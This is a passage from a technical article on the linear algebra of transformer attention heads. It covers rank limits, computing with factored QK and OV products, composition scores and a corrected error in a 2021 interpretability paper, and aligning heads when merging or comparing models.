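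That example depends on a zero vector in a residual stream only one number wide. The limit is clearer in a more ordinary pattern, where each of n tokens attends most to itself and divides the rest of its attention equally among the others. Equal weights within a row require equal scores, so subtracting the first column of the score matrix from each of the others leaves columns that, in rows 2 to n, are zero except on the diagonal. These columns have rank n − 1. Subtracting columns is a matrix multiplication and cannot raise the rank, so the score matrix has rank at least n − 1. A head with d_head = 64 therefore cannot produce this pattern exactly on a text of more than 65 tokens. The same holds under a causal mask, because the entries above the diagonal can then take any value, but those below it are still zero and those on it are still nonzero.

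Bhojanapalli and colleagues proposed setting d_head to the sequence length, regardless of the number of heads. They tested this on BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words, mostly on texts of 128 tokens. The table gives some of their results on SQuAD, a question-answering test scored by word overlap (F1), and on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. All models have 24 layers.

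| d_model | Heads × d_head | Parameters | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 × 128 | 336M | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 × 64 | 336M | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 336M | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 512 | 8 × 128 | 168M | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 512 | 16 × 128 | 218M | 90.43 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 8 × 256 | 218M | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 32 × 128 | 319M | 90.95 | 84.9 |

At d_model = 1,024, using more, smaller heads gave slightly worse results. The main result, in the last row, is that a model with half the residual width and slightly fewer parameters matched the best of the larger models. In a second experiment, six-layer language models with d_model = 256 and d_head = 32 beat standard ones with d_model = 512.

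These experiments support the theorem less than they first appear to. The language models improved even though their d_head of 32 was far below the maximum text length of 256 tokens. The two BERT models with 218 million parameters have the same total attention width, but one has more heads and the other has larger ones, and their scores are within the reported error of each other. The results do support giving attention more total width than d_model, at least when d_model is small.

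### What later work found

Most model builders did not follow the proposal. In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024), Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna noted that most transformers still used a d_head between 64 and 128, even though d_model had grown from 512 in the original transformer to 8,192 in LLaMA.

Small heads can work partly because attention patterns rarely need to be exact. If the queries and keys of 1,000 tokens lie at the same 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle, which needs only d_head = 2, each query has its largest dot product with its own key. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough number then makes every token attend almost entirely to itself. But for a token to give itself 150 times as much attention as it gives either nearest neighbour, its score with its own key must be about 250,000.

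*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) proves that one fixed pair of W_Q and W_K can approximate every sparse attention pattern, meaning one where each token attends to only a few others, if the input vectors are chosen to suit the pattern. The d_head this takes grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. That slow growth is more informative than the exact number of dimensions, because the guarantee has large constants. For 1,024 tokens that each attend to one token, with every unwanted weight below a tenth of the wanted one, the formula gives about 4,800 dimensions.

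The softmax can raise the rank because it exponentiates each score separately. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 1, but exponentiating each entry gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, e), which has rank 2. Linear attention leaves out the softmax to reduce computation, and *MHLA* (2026) reports that the rank of the resulting attention matrices never exceeds the head dimension, however long the text. For attention with the softmax, *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) derives diminishing returns from a larger d_head, particularly on long sequences.

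Low rank can still be a serious handicap, but the number of tokens is the wrong thing to compare it with. Amsel and colleagues studied a head that has to find, among several points on a sphere, the one nearest to a given point y. For vectors of length 1,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 xᵀy

so the nearest point has the largest dot product with y, and a head whose QK product is a large multiple of the identity solves the task. That product has full rank. With heads of rank r in d dimensions, the number of heads needed for a relative error ε grows roughly like (d/r)^(1/ε). This holds even with only two points to choose from, and even if each head may compute its attention weights by any function of y and an r-dimensional projection of the points.

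Kuang and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a task learned from examples in the prompt. They gave six-layer transformers a series of vectors, each paired with its dot product with a hidden vector, and trained them to predict the dot product for the next vector. The error stayed high unless d_head was nearly as large as the dimension of the input vectors. To remedy this, they replaced W_Qᵀ W_K with a structured matrix, which has high rank but few parameters. One such design has full rank and needs about 2 × d_model^1.5 parameters, or roughly 43,000 for d_model = 768, less than half as many as W_Q and W_K have together.

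Both tasks use random vectors that point in every direction. Text may need far fewer, and the spectra of trained heads bear on that.

### How several heads exceed the limit of one

On the output side, ranks add. If all twelve heads of a GPT-2 small layer had the same attention pattern, the layer would act as one head whose OV product is the sum

W_O¹ W_V¹ + W_O² W_V² + … + W_O¹² W_V¹²

The sum of the twelve heads' output-value products equals the full 768 × 768 output matrix times the twelve value matrices stacked vertically, so its rank can reach 768. Twelve heads that attend to the same token can therefore copy its whole residual vector, each moving 64 dimensions of it.

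The sum reaches 768 only if the heads write to independent directions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used this independence to prove that layers with wider heads are strictly more expressive. When the heads' outputs are independent, no head can correct an error in another's attention pattern, so a standard layer would have to match a layer with wider heads head by head. It cannot, because its QK products have lower rank.

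Each head in a real layer has its own softmax, so scores do not add in this way. If a layer summed its heads' scores before a single softmax, stacking the query matrices and the key matrices would turn the twelve heads into one with d_head = 768. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) makes this point about heads whose scores add linearly. With separate softmaxes, each head can find the right token for some queries and contribute little for the rest.

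Adler analysed a lookup task in which each of m items has one partner that the layer must find. When m is much larger than d_model, the items' vectors overlap, and every pair stored in a head adds noise to the scores of the others. Splitting a fixed total of key dimensions among more heads puts fewer pairs in each head, which reduces the noise. In his model, which takes the largest score over the heads instead of a softmax, the best number of heads grows in proportion to m / d_model. Many small heads also did better in a one-layer transformer with GPT-2's embeddings.

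Adler's result favours many small heads and Amsel and colleagues' favours one large head because the tasks differ. Adler's finite list of pairs can be divided among heads, whereas nearest-neighbour search has to work for vectors in any direction. Amsel and colleagues also proved that with a second, nonlinear layer, a manageable number of low-rank heads can approximate the search when the context is short, and they conjectured that long contexts need full rank.

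Training may also favour many heads because each head searches for the right attention pattern independently, so more heads mean more chances of finding it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) proposes this explanation after finding that more heads improved performance on two synthetic tasks in small transformers with head dimensions of 4, 8 and 16. On one of the tasks, predicting cellular automata (rows of cells that change by a fixed local rule), a larger d_head also lowered the training loss for the same number of heads.

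## Computing with the products without forming them

The low rank that limits what a head can do also means that analysing its products takes less memory and compute. In GPT-2 small, one head's token-to-token output matrix W_U W_OV W_E has 50,257 × 50,257 entries, which fill about 10 GB at 4 bytes an entry. The matrices for all 144 heads would fill about 1.5 TB. But each matrix is the product of a 50,257 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,257 matrix, which together fill only about 26 MB.

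Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such matrices as two factors whenever possible. Researchers can then compute most of what they want to know about the large matrix from the two thin factors and a few 64 × 64 matrices.

Below, A is the tall factor, B is the wide one, and p is the width between them. For the token-to-token output matrix, A = W_U W_O, B = W_V W_E and p = 64. The running example is the QK product from the earlier example with d_model = 3 and d_head = 2, so A = W_Qᵀ, B = W_K and p = 2:

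| Matrix | Rows |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) |
| B | (1, 2, 0), (3, 0, 1) |
| AB | (1, 2, 0), (3, 0, 1), (5, 4, 1) |

### Vectors, rows and long chains

Multiplying a vector x by B and then by A gives ABx without forming AB. Because Bx has only p entries, this takes 6.4 million multiplications for a token-to-token matrix, compared with 2.5 billion for the full matrix. An attention head does the same thing when it computes a short value vector and then maps it to a longer output vector.

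Row i of AB is row i of A times B, so a program can compute any row without the others. Elhage and colleagues interpreted one-layer models by looking for the largest entries in these matrices. To find those entries, a program can compute 1,000 rows at a time, using about 200 MB of memory, and keep only the largest entries from each batch.

Elhage and colleagues advise splitting a chain of matrices at its narrowest point. The chain W_U W_O W_V W_E passes through widths of 50,257, 768, 64, 768 and 50,257, so the split goes between W_O and W_V, where the width is 64. Splitting at 768 would give the same product, but the two factors would hold 12 times as many numbers, and the small matrices in the calculations below would be 768 × 768 rather than 64 × 64.

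### Eigenvalues and trace

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of AB come from the much smaller matrix BA. Suppose BAv = λv with λ not zero. Multiplying both sides by A gives

AB(Av) = λ(Av)

Suppose BAv = λv, where v and λ are nonzero. Then AB(Av) = A(BAv) = λAv. Av is not zero, because otherwise BAv would be zero too, so Av is an eigenvector of AB with the same eigenvalue λ. The same argument works with A and B exchanged, so AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. In the running example, BA has rows (1, 2) and (5, 1), and its eigenvalues are 1 ± √10, or about 4.16 and −2.16. AB has these two eigenvalues and a zero. A token-to-token matrix has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues and at least 50,193 zero eigenvalues.

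The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so AB and BA have the same trace. In the example it is 1 + 0 + 1 for AB and 1 + 1 for BA. The quickest way to compute it is to multiply each entry of A by the matching entry of Bᵀ and add up the results:

tr(AB) = Σ_i Σ_k A_ik B_ki

Both quantities help to find heads that copy. If a diagonal entry of W_U W_OV W_E is positive, attending to the corresponding token raises its score as the next token. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a weighted combination of tokens that raises the scores of that same combination. Based on the eigenvalues, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be copying.

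TransformerLens summarizes the eigenvalues with a copying score, Σλ / Σ|λ|, which is 1 when all of them are positive and −1 when all are negative. Its notebook computes this score for the token-to-token matrices of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in a few seconds. The scores correlate highly with those computed from W_OV alone, but there are outliers that the notebook does not explain.

Such a calculation can save more by regrouping. For these matrices,

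BA = W_V (W_E W_U) W_O

and the 768 × 768 matrix in the brackets is the same for every head. Computing it once takes about 30 billion multiplications, after which each head needs only about 41 million.

Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but don't prove it. The matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first diagonal entry is negative, so the first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues warned about such cases, which can arise because a matrix's eigenvectors need not be orthogonal.

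### The Frobenius norm

The squared Frobenius norm of any matrix X is the trace of XᵀX. With X = AB, this gives

‖AB‖² = tr(BᵀAᵀAB) = tr(AᵀA BBᵀ)

The last step moves Bᵀ from the front of the chain to the back, which doesn't change the trace. AᵀA and BBᵀ are both p × p and symmetric, so the trace of their product is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the running example, AᵀA has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), and BBᵀ has rows (5, 3) and (3, 10). The sum is 25 + 6 + 6 + 20 = 57. Adding the squares of the nine entries of AB also gives 57, so the norm is √57, about 7.55.

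### The SVD in four steps

The singular value decomposition of AB also needs only thin and small matrices:

1. Decompose the tall factor: A = U_A S_A V_Aᵀ. Here U_A has the shape of A, and S_A and V_A are p × p.
2. Decompose the wide factor: B = U_B S_B V_Bᵀ. Here V_B has the shape of Bᵀ, and U_B and S_B are p × p.
3. Multiply the four small matrices in the middle, S_A V_Aᵀ U_B S_B, and decompose the p × p result as U_m S_m V_mᵀ.
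4. Recombine the parts: the output directions are U_A U_m, the singular values are S_m, and the input directions are V_B V_m.

Substituting the decompositions into AB shows why this works:

AB = U_A (S_A V_Aᵀ U_B S_B) V_Bᵀ = (U_A U_m) S_m (V_B V_m)ᵀ

The columns of U_A have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Since U_m is orthogonal, the columns of U_A U_m have the same properties, and so do those of V_B V_m by the same argument. The right-hand side is therefore an SVD.

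In the running example, A has singular values 2.45 and 1, and B has 3.38 and 1.90. The middle matrix has rows (6.49, 2.88) and (−2.09, 1.49), up to the choice of signs. Its singular values, 7.23 and 2.17, are also those of AB, and their squares add up to 57, the squared Frobenius norm of AB. They differ from the products 2.45 × 3.38 and 1 × 1.90 because A and B stretch different directions in head space the most, a mismatch that the middle matrix accounts for.

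If only the singular values matter, a shortcut is to take the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA BBᵀ. This is less precise than the four steps, which avoid squaring the singular values. Numbers with 32 bits carry about seven significant digits, so a singular value 3,000 times smaller than the largest is lost in rounding once squared.

### The FactoredMatrix class

TransformerLens implements these methods in its FactoredMatrix class, which stores A and B and behaves much like the matrix AB. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025) carries out the SVD in the four steps above. The table gives the approximate number of multiplications for one token-to-token matrix once A and B are ready. Preparing A and B takes about 5 billion more.

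| Task | In the class | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a vector | M @ x | 6 million |
| Trace | no method | 3 million |
| Eigenvalues | M.eigenvalues | 200 million |
| Frobenius norm from AᵀA and BBᵀ | no method | 400 million |
| SVD | M.svd() | a few billion |
| Form the full matrix | M.AB | 162 billion |

Finding the eigenvalues or the SVD of the full matrix would take on the order of 50,257³ multiplications, or about 127 trillion.

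When a program multiplies a FactoredMatrix by another matrix, the class compares its inner width with the dimension the two matrices share, and factors the result at the smaller of the two. In one example from the notebook, multiplying a 5 × 5 matrix of rank 2 by a 5 × 300 matrix gives a result that keeps the inner width of 2. The product of two FactoredMatrix objects is another FactoredMatrix, so a researcher can write a chain through several heads without planning the order of multiplication.

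A FactoredMatrix can also hold many matrices at once. In TransformerLens, model.OV is a single FactoredMatrix of shape [12, 12, 768, 768], with one 768 × 768 product for each head in each layer. Multiplying it by the embedding and unembedding gives all 144 token-to-token matrices, whose factors take up about 3.7 GB.

The class calculates the Frobenius norm from the singular values rather than from AᵀA and BBᵀ. This is slower the first time, but the class stores the SVD and reuses it. The notebook lists the trace among the class's supported operations, but the 2025 source has no method for it, so users have to sum the eigenvalues or multiply the entries as shown above.

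In most libraries Vh means the transposed matrix of input directions, but in TransformerLens it holds the directions as columns, according to the reference page *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*. The property BA raises an error unless AB is square, because B can be multiplied by A only if B has as many columns as A has rows.

collapse_l and collapse_r each return a single thin matrix. collapse_l drops the output directions and returns S Vᵀ, which has only 64 rows for a GPT-2 head. Its columns have the same lengths and dot products as the columns of AB. In the token-to-token output matrix, each column gives the effect of attending to one token, so a researcher can compare the effects of two tokens using 64 numbers for each. collapse_r preserves the lengths and dot products of the rows of AB. make_even replaces A and B with two factors that have the same product and share the singular values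 equally.

### Composition scores

Small matrices also make it practical to compare every pair of heads. A later head can read what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream through its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition and measure each with a score. A prime marks the later head's matrices:

| Type | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | ‖W_QK′ᵀ W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK′‖ ‖W_OV‖) |
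| K-composition | ‖W_QK′ W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK′‖ ‖W_OV‖) |
| V-composition | ‖W_OV′ W_OV‖ / (‖W_OV′‖ ‖W_OV‖) |

All norms are Frobenius norms. The K-composition score, for example, contains W_QK′ W_OV because the later head multiplies the residual vectors at its key positions by W_QK′, and each of those vectors includes an output of W_OV.

The numerator is the norm of a chain of four factors, W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ W_O W_V. The two heads meet in the 64 × 64 matrix C = W_K′ W_O, and the norm formula becomes

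‖W_QK′ W_OV‖² = tr(W_Q′W_Q′ᵀ · C · W_V W_Vᵀ · Cᵀ)

Every matrix on the right is 64 × 64. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so there are 28,512 scores, three for each pair. Computing all the numerators this way takes about 105 billion multiplications, fewer than it takes to form the token-to-token matrix of a single head.

The score is easier to interpret once it is written in terms of singular values. The post *formalizing composition* does this for a general product of a later matrix and an earlier one. The squared numerator is the sum, over all pairs of directions, of

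(σ′_i σ_j)² cos² θ_ij

where σ′_i and σ_j are singular values of the later and the earlier matrix, and θ_ij is the angle between the later matrix's i-th input direction and the earlier matrix's j-th output direction. The squared denominator is the same sum without the cosines. The squared score is therefore a weighted average of the squared cosines, and directions with large singular values count most.

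A score of 1 is therefore almost impossible for a real pair of heads. If both matrices have 64 equal singular values and the later one reads exactly the 64-dimensional space that the earlier one writes to, the squared cosines average 1/64 and the score is only 0.125. The score reaches 1 only if both matrices have rank 1 and the later one reads the same direction that the earlier one writes to. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 1/768, so unrelated heads score about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, so zero meant no more composition than chance.

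According to the post, Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a smaller denominator, √Σ_k (σ′_k σ_k)², which pairs the largest singular value of one matrix with the largest of the other, and so on. Their score reaches 1 when the two heads share the same directions and rank them in the same order, so the pair of heads above would score 1 instead of 0.125. The denominator requires the singular values of both matrices, which are already available if a program calculates the norms through the SVD.

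Composition scores also depend on how the weights were preprocessed. By default, TransformerLens folds part of layer normalization into the weights when it loads a model, and removes the mean from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. This changes the norms in the scores but not the model's predictions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira found in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) that this preprocessing alters the scores substantially. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both prepared the weights in the same way.

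### The error in the 2021 paper

Elhage and colleagues wrote their own library for chains of low-rank matrices, which sped up several calculations by moving a factor from one end of the chain to the other. This works for the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same for AB and BA. The library also did it for the Frobenius norm, which can differ between AB and BA. In a correction added to the paper, Chris Olah suggests that whoever wrote the code may have applied the rule for eigenvalues to singular values.

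The smallest counterexample has p = 1. Let A be the column (1, 0) and B the row (0, 1). Then

AB has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), with norm 1

BA = 0·1 + 1·0 = 0, with norm 0

Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and therefore a trace of 0, so the eigenvalue rule holds even though their norms differ. The norm depends on the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of (AB)ᵀAB = BᵀAᵀAB. Moving Bᵀ from the front of this product to the end preserves the nonzero eigenvalues and gives AᵀABBᵀ, the formula used above. The library instead swapped A and B before taking the norm, so its result depends on (BA)ᵀBA, a different matrix.

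The counterexample also describes a possible pair of heads. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and each head has one. The earlier head reads the second coordinate (W_V = [0 1]) and writes to the first. The later head's keys and queries both read the first coordinate (W_Q′ = W_K′ = [1 0]). The later head's keys depend entirely on what the earlier head wrote, and the K-composition score is 1, but the library would have returned 0.

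For K-composition, the library computed the norm of either W_K′ W_O W_V W_Q′ᵀ or W_V W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ W_O. Both products contain W_V W_Q′ᵀ, which is large only when the earlier head's values and the later head's queries read the same directions of the residual stream. The true composition score can be large without this overlap.

Induction heads happen to meet this condition. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it, which lets the model continue a repeated phrase. In the simplest version, a first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position. The induction head's keys read that copy, and its queries read the identity of the current token. To find a match, the queries and the first-layer head's values have to read token identity from the same directions. The faulty calculation therefore gave a large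 result for this pair and filtered out other kinds of composition.

Unlike the true norm, the faulty number also changed with the coordinates of head space. Inserting a random change of basis M is therefore a simple test for any function that should depend only on the products. Another test is to compare the function's result with an ordinary calculation on a small matrix. In TransformerLens' notebook, both methods give a norm of 9.9105 for a random 5 × 5 matrix of rank 2.

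Only one diagram in the paper was wrong, the one showing composition between the first- and second-layer heads of a two-layer model without MLP layers. The original showed significant K-composition with a single first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and no significant Q- or V-composition. Elhage and colleagues concluded that most of the heads work alone. The corrected diagram shows the same strong link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. This extra information lets an induction head match more than one preceding token. The paper had already described such heads in other two-layer models.

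The correction weakens the claim that the model has almost no composition, but it does not undermine the account of induction heads. The evidence for that account included the eigenvalues of the heads' matrices, and the rule the library used is correct for eigenvalues. The claim that V-composition matters little in this model also has support that does not depend on composition scores. When Elhage and colleagues removed the paths through two successive value-moving heads, the loss changed only slightly.

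### Comparing subspaces instead of products

Even when a program calculates it correctly, the composition score can be large because of a few strong directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues proposed a measure that ignores the singular values. For K-composition, take an orthonormal basis U of the space that the earlier head writes to and an orthonormal basis U′ of the space that the later head's keys read, each a 768 × 64 matrix. Their Projection Kernel is

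PK = ‖Uᵀ U′‖²

This is again the norm of a 64 × 64 matrix. It ranges from 0 for orthogonal spaces to 64 for identical ones, and averages 64² / 768, about 5.3, for two random 64-dimensional spaces. It depends only on the spaces, so the choice of coordinates for head space doesn't affect it. It also leaves out W_Q′ and W_V, which the composition score includes.

In a test on a two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens, the Projection Kernel was large for only two pairs of heads, which matched each of the two previous-token heads with the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and relatively high for many others.

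In GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree across all pairs, with a rank correlation between 0.84 and 0.89 depending on the type of composition. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the ones a researcher would look at, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19.

To decide which ranking was more useful, Yamagiwa and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Earlier work had labelled the heads that matter for this task, and Yamagiwa and colleagues added some more, for a total of 36 out of 144. They ranked the pairs by each measure and checked how well the top of the ranking picked out labelled heads. The results are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three types of composition, and higher is better. The simple score is ‖W_Q′ W_O‖ / (‖W_Q′‖ ‖W_O‖) for Q-composition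 and its equivalents for the other two types.

| Model | Projection Kernel | Composition score | Simple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.303 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.222 |

The Projection Kernel did best on average in all three models, although the simple score and two other similarity measures beat it on V-composition in GPT-2 small. The simple score also did better than the composition score, even though the simple score depends on the coordinates of head space. The trained factors could contain useful information that their products don't, or the simple score could have done better because, like the Projection Kernel, it leaves out the two outer factors.

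All the labels come from one task, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may pick up relationships between heads that the labels don't cover. A weakness of the Projection Kernel is that it counts all 64 directions equally, so overlap in directions a head barely uses raises the result as much as overlap in its strongest directions.

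## Standard forms for the factors and comparing two models

Because many pairs of factors have the same product, a researcher can swap a head's trained factors for a more convenient pair. The TransformerLens option refactor_factored_attn_matrices, which is off by default, does this. It computes the SVD of each product from the thin factors and builds new factors from the result.

The formulas in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, a reference page, are for row vectors. In the column convention, write the two decompositions as

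W_OV = U S Vᵀ  and  W_QK = U′ S′ V′ᵀ

where the 64 columns of U and U′ are output directions, the 64 columns of V and V′ are input directions, and S and S′ are diagonal 64 × 64 matrices of singular values. The new factors are

W_O = U  and  W_V = S Vᵀ

W_Q = √S′ U′ᵀ  and  W_K = √S′ V′ᵀ

Multiplying each pair gives back the original product. The library decomposes the transpose of W_OV, so its U holds the input directions that V holds here.

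### Where the singular values go

On the output side, all the singular values go into W_V. The columns of W_O then have length 1 and are at right angles, so W_O preserves lengths:

‖W_O r‖² = rᵀ Uᵀ U r = ‖r‖²

The averaged value vector r is therefore as long as the vector the head writes to the residual stream, which is the reason given on the reference page for this choice. Each value vector is also as long as its message, so plots of attention weight times value length, like those of Elhage and colleagues, no longer depend on an arbitrary basis.

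Queries and keys play the same part in a dot product, so W_Q and W_K each get the square root of every singular value. Row n of each matrix then has length √σ_n. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, pushes the factors towards a similar balance.

For the running QK example, whose singular values are 7.23 and 2.17, the new factors are:

| | Head coordinate 1 | Head coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
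| Row of W_Q | (0.72, 0.96, 2.41) | (0.75, −1.24, 0.27) |
| Row of W_K | (2.16, 1.53, 0.47) | (−0.75, 1.19, −0.45) |
| Length of each row | 2.69 | 1.47 |
| Query of (1, 0, 1) | 3.13 | 1.02 |
| Key of (1, 1, 0) | 3.69 | 0.44 |

The score is 11.55 + 0.45 = 12, as before. The two pairs of factors from the original example, which differed by a change of basis M, both give this pair, apart from signs.

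### Biases

The library moves the redundant value biases of a layer's heads into the output bias. For queries and keys, it decomposes the 769 × 769 product, whose extra constant coordinate carries b_Q and b_K, and splits the last column off the new factors to get the new biases. This keeps every score exact but weakens the standard form, because the rows of W_Q are orthogonal only when the bias column is included. Without that column, the dot product of distinct rows i and j is −b_i b_j, where b_i and b_j are their bias entries. The singular values are also those of the 769 × 769 product, not of W_QK. The post *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* treats the extra coordinate as bookkeeping that complicates the analysis of QK products, and develops an alternative that keeps one fixed matrix at the core of the score.

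### What freedom remains

Suppose M turns one standard pair (W_Q, W_K) into another with the same singular values. In the standard form without biases, W_Q W_Qᵀ and W_K W_Kᵀ both equal S′, so M has to satisfy

M S′ Mᵀ = S′  and  M⁻ᵀ S′ M⁻¹ = S′

These rearrange to M S′ = S′ M⁻ᵀ and M⁻ᵀ S′ = S′ M. Using one after the other gives

M S′² = S′ M⁻ᵀ S′ = S′² M

Entry (i, j) of this equation is M_ij (σ_j² − σ_i²) = 0, so M_ij is zero wherever σ_i and σ_j differ. If all the singular values differ, M is diagonal, and each diagonal entry must be 1 or −1 because M S′ Mᵀ = S′. This reduces the 4,096 continuous degrees of freedom to 64 choices of sign. If k singular values are equal, M can also contain any k × k orthogonal matrix acting on those coordinates. The same holds for N on the output side.

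Exact ties between singular values are unlikely in trained weights, but near ties cause a similar problem. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular directions along the axes. The matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) is almost the same, yet its singular directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Two heads with nearly equal products can therefore have quite different standard forms.

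The standard form does not guarantee interpretable coordinates. The reference page describes the method as experimental and states only a hope that some factorizations are easier to interpret than others. An SVD always returns perpendicular directions, even when the head reads or writes features along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose a head reads two features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and writes them with equal strength to two perpendicular directions. The input directions of its SVD are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), the normalized sum and difference of the two feature directions, so neither coordinate corresponds to a single feature.

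The QK half of the rewriting is also unsuitable for a model with RoPE, because it would change the predictions.

### Averaging two models

Entry-by-entry differences between the W_Q matrices of two models reflect both real differences and arbitrary choices of basis, which can be separated only by comparing the products of the factors.

Averaging weights, a common way to merge two trained models into one, runs into the same problem. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, work through the case of two heads with the same QK product but factors that differ by M. Averaging the query matrices and the key matrices separately gives the product

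¼ W_Qᵀ (I + M⁻¹)(I + M) W_K

If M multiplies every key by c, averaging the factors gives the original product times (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4. This factor is 1.33 for c = 3 and 25.5 for c = 100, so averaging two heads with identical scores can multiply those scores by any number above 1. If M is −I, the average is zero.

The standard form does not remove this danger, because it does not fix the signs of the rows. In the running example, flipping the second row of both W_Q and W_K gives an equally valid standard form, but averaging the two versions sets both second rows to zero. The averaged head keeps the singular value 7.23 and loses 2.17.

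Maurya and colleagues therefore merge the products and factor the result afterwards. Their method merges models fine-tuned from one pretrained model for different tasks. It solves a least-squares problem for each product so that the merged head's scores or outputs are close to those of the original heads on a small set of sample inputs. A penalty also keeps the merged product close to the original products, particularly in directions that the inputs use. The method merges the parts of the network in order and feeds each part the vectors produced by the parts already merged, so that later parts can correct earlier errors.

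The merged product may have too high a rank to fit in a head of the original size. With d_head = 1, averaging a product with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) gives half the identity, which has rank 2. The average of two GPT-2 heads' products could likewise have rank 128. For both products, Maurya and colleagues keep the d_head largest singular values, or more if a slower model is acceptable, and scale each factor by the square roots of those values. They report better results than strong merging baselines even at the original rank.

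### Matching heads between independently trained models

Models trained from different random starts need more alignment, because head 3 of a layer in one model may do the job of head 7 in the other. Their residual streams also use different coordinates. Researchers test an alignment by looking for *linear mode connectivity*, which holds if every weighted average of the two sets of weights, from one model to the other, has a low loss. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, measure the failure by the loss barrier, the largest value along the path of

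L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − (λ L(θ_A) + (1 − λ) L(θ_B))

where θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two models, L is the loss, and λ runs from 0 to 1.

They treat the QK and OV products as the canonical description of a head, so that they need not search over M and N to decide which heads correspond. The method first finds one orthogonal matrix O for the whole residual stream. It collects the weights that read from or write to the stream in each model, as vectors in the columns of R_A and R_B, and minimizes ‖R_A − O R_B‖². The solution is the product of the two orthogonal matrices in the SVD of R_A R_Bᵀ. Then the cost of pairing head i of model A with head j of model B is

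C_ij = ‖W_QK^(A,i) − O W_QK^(B,j) Oᵀ‖² + ‖W_OV^(A,i) − O W_OV^(B,j) Oᵀ‖²

A layer with twelve heads has 144 of these costs, and a standard assignment algorithm finds the cheapest one-to-one pairing. The sum gives more influence to whichever product has the larger entries. A program does not need the full 768 × 768 matrices for this. After the factors of model B have been rotated by O, the squared distance needs only the two norms and

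tr(W_QK^(A)ᵀ W_QK^(B)) = tr(W_Q^(A) W_Q^(B)ᵀ · W_K^(B) W_K^(A)ᵀ)

which involves two 64 × 64 matrices.

This alignment, called weight matching, uses only the weights and no data. Theus and colleagues then refine it with learned matching, which adjusts O and the pairings by gradient descent to reduce the loss of models near the middle of the path. They tested Vision Transformers, which classify images, and small six-layer GPT-2-style models that they trained on books.

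| Alignment | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Text, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering the residual coordinates only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching left the head pairings almost unchanged and mainly made small corrections to O. This is some evidence that comparing products pairs the heads sensibly, but the pairings may also have changed little because discrete pairings are hard to improve by gradient descent.

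The learned transformations include a rotation of the residual stream and a reordering of heads, but no M or N. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the method for overlooking this freedom inside each head. The omission matters because linear interpolation averages the factors, and two matched heads can still have factors in different coordinates.

### Billion-parameter models

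Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, add M and N. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fold the learned parts of the normalization layers into the neighbouring weights, which makes a rotation of the residual stream exact.
2. Find the rotation and an overall scale for the residual stream, pair the heads by the cost C_ij, and pair the neurons of the layers between attention layers.
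3. Find an M and an N for each pair of heads.
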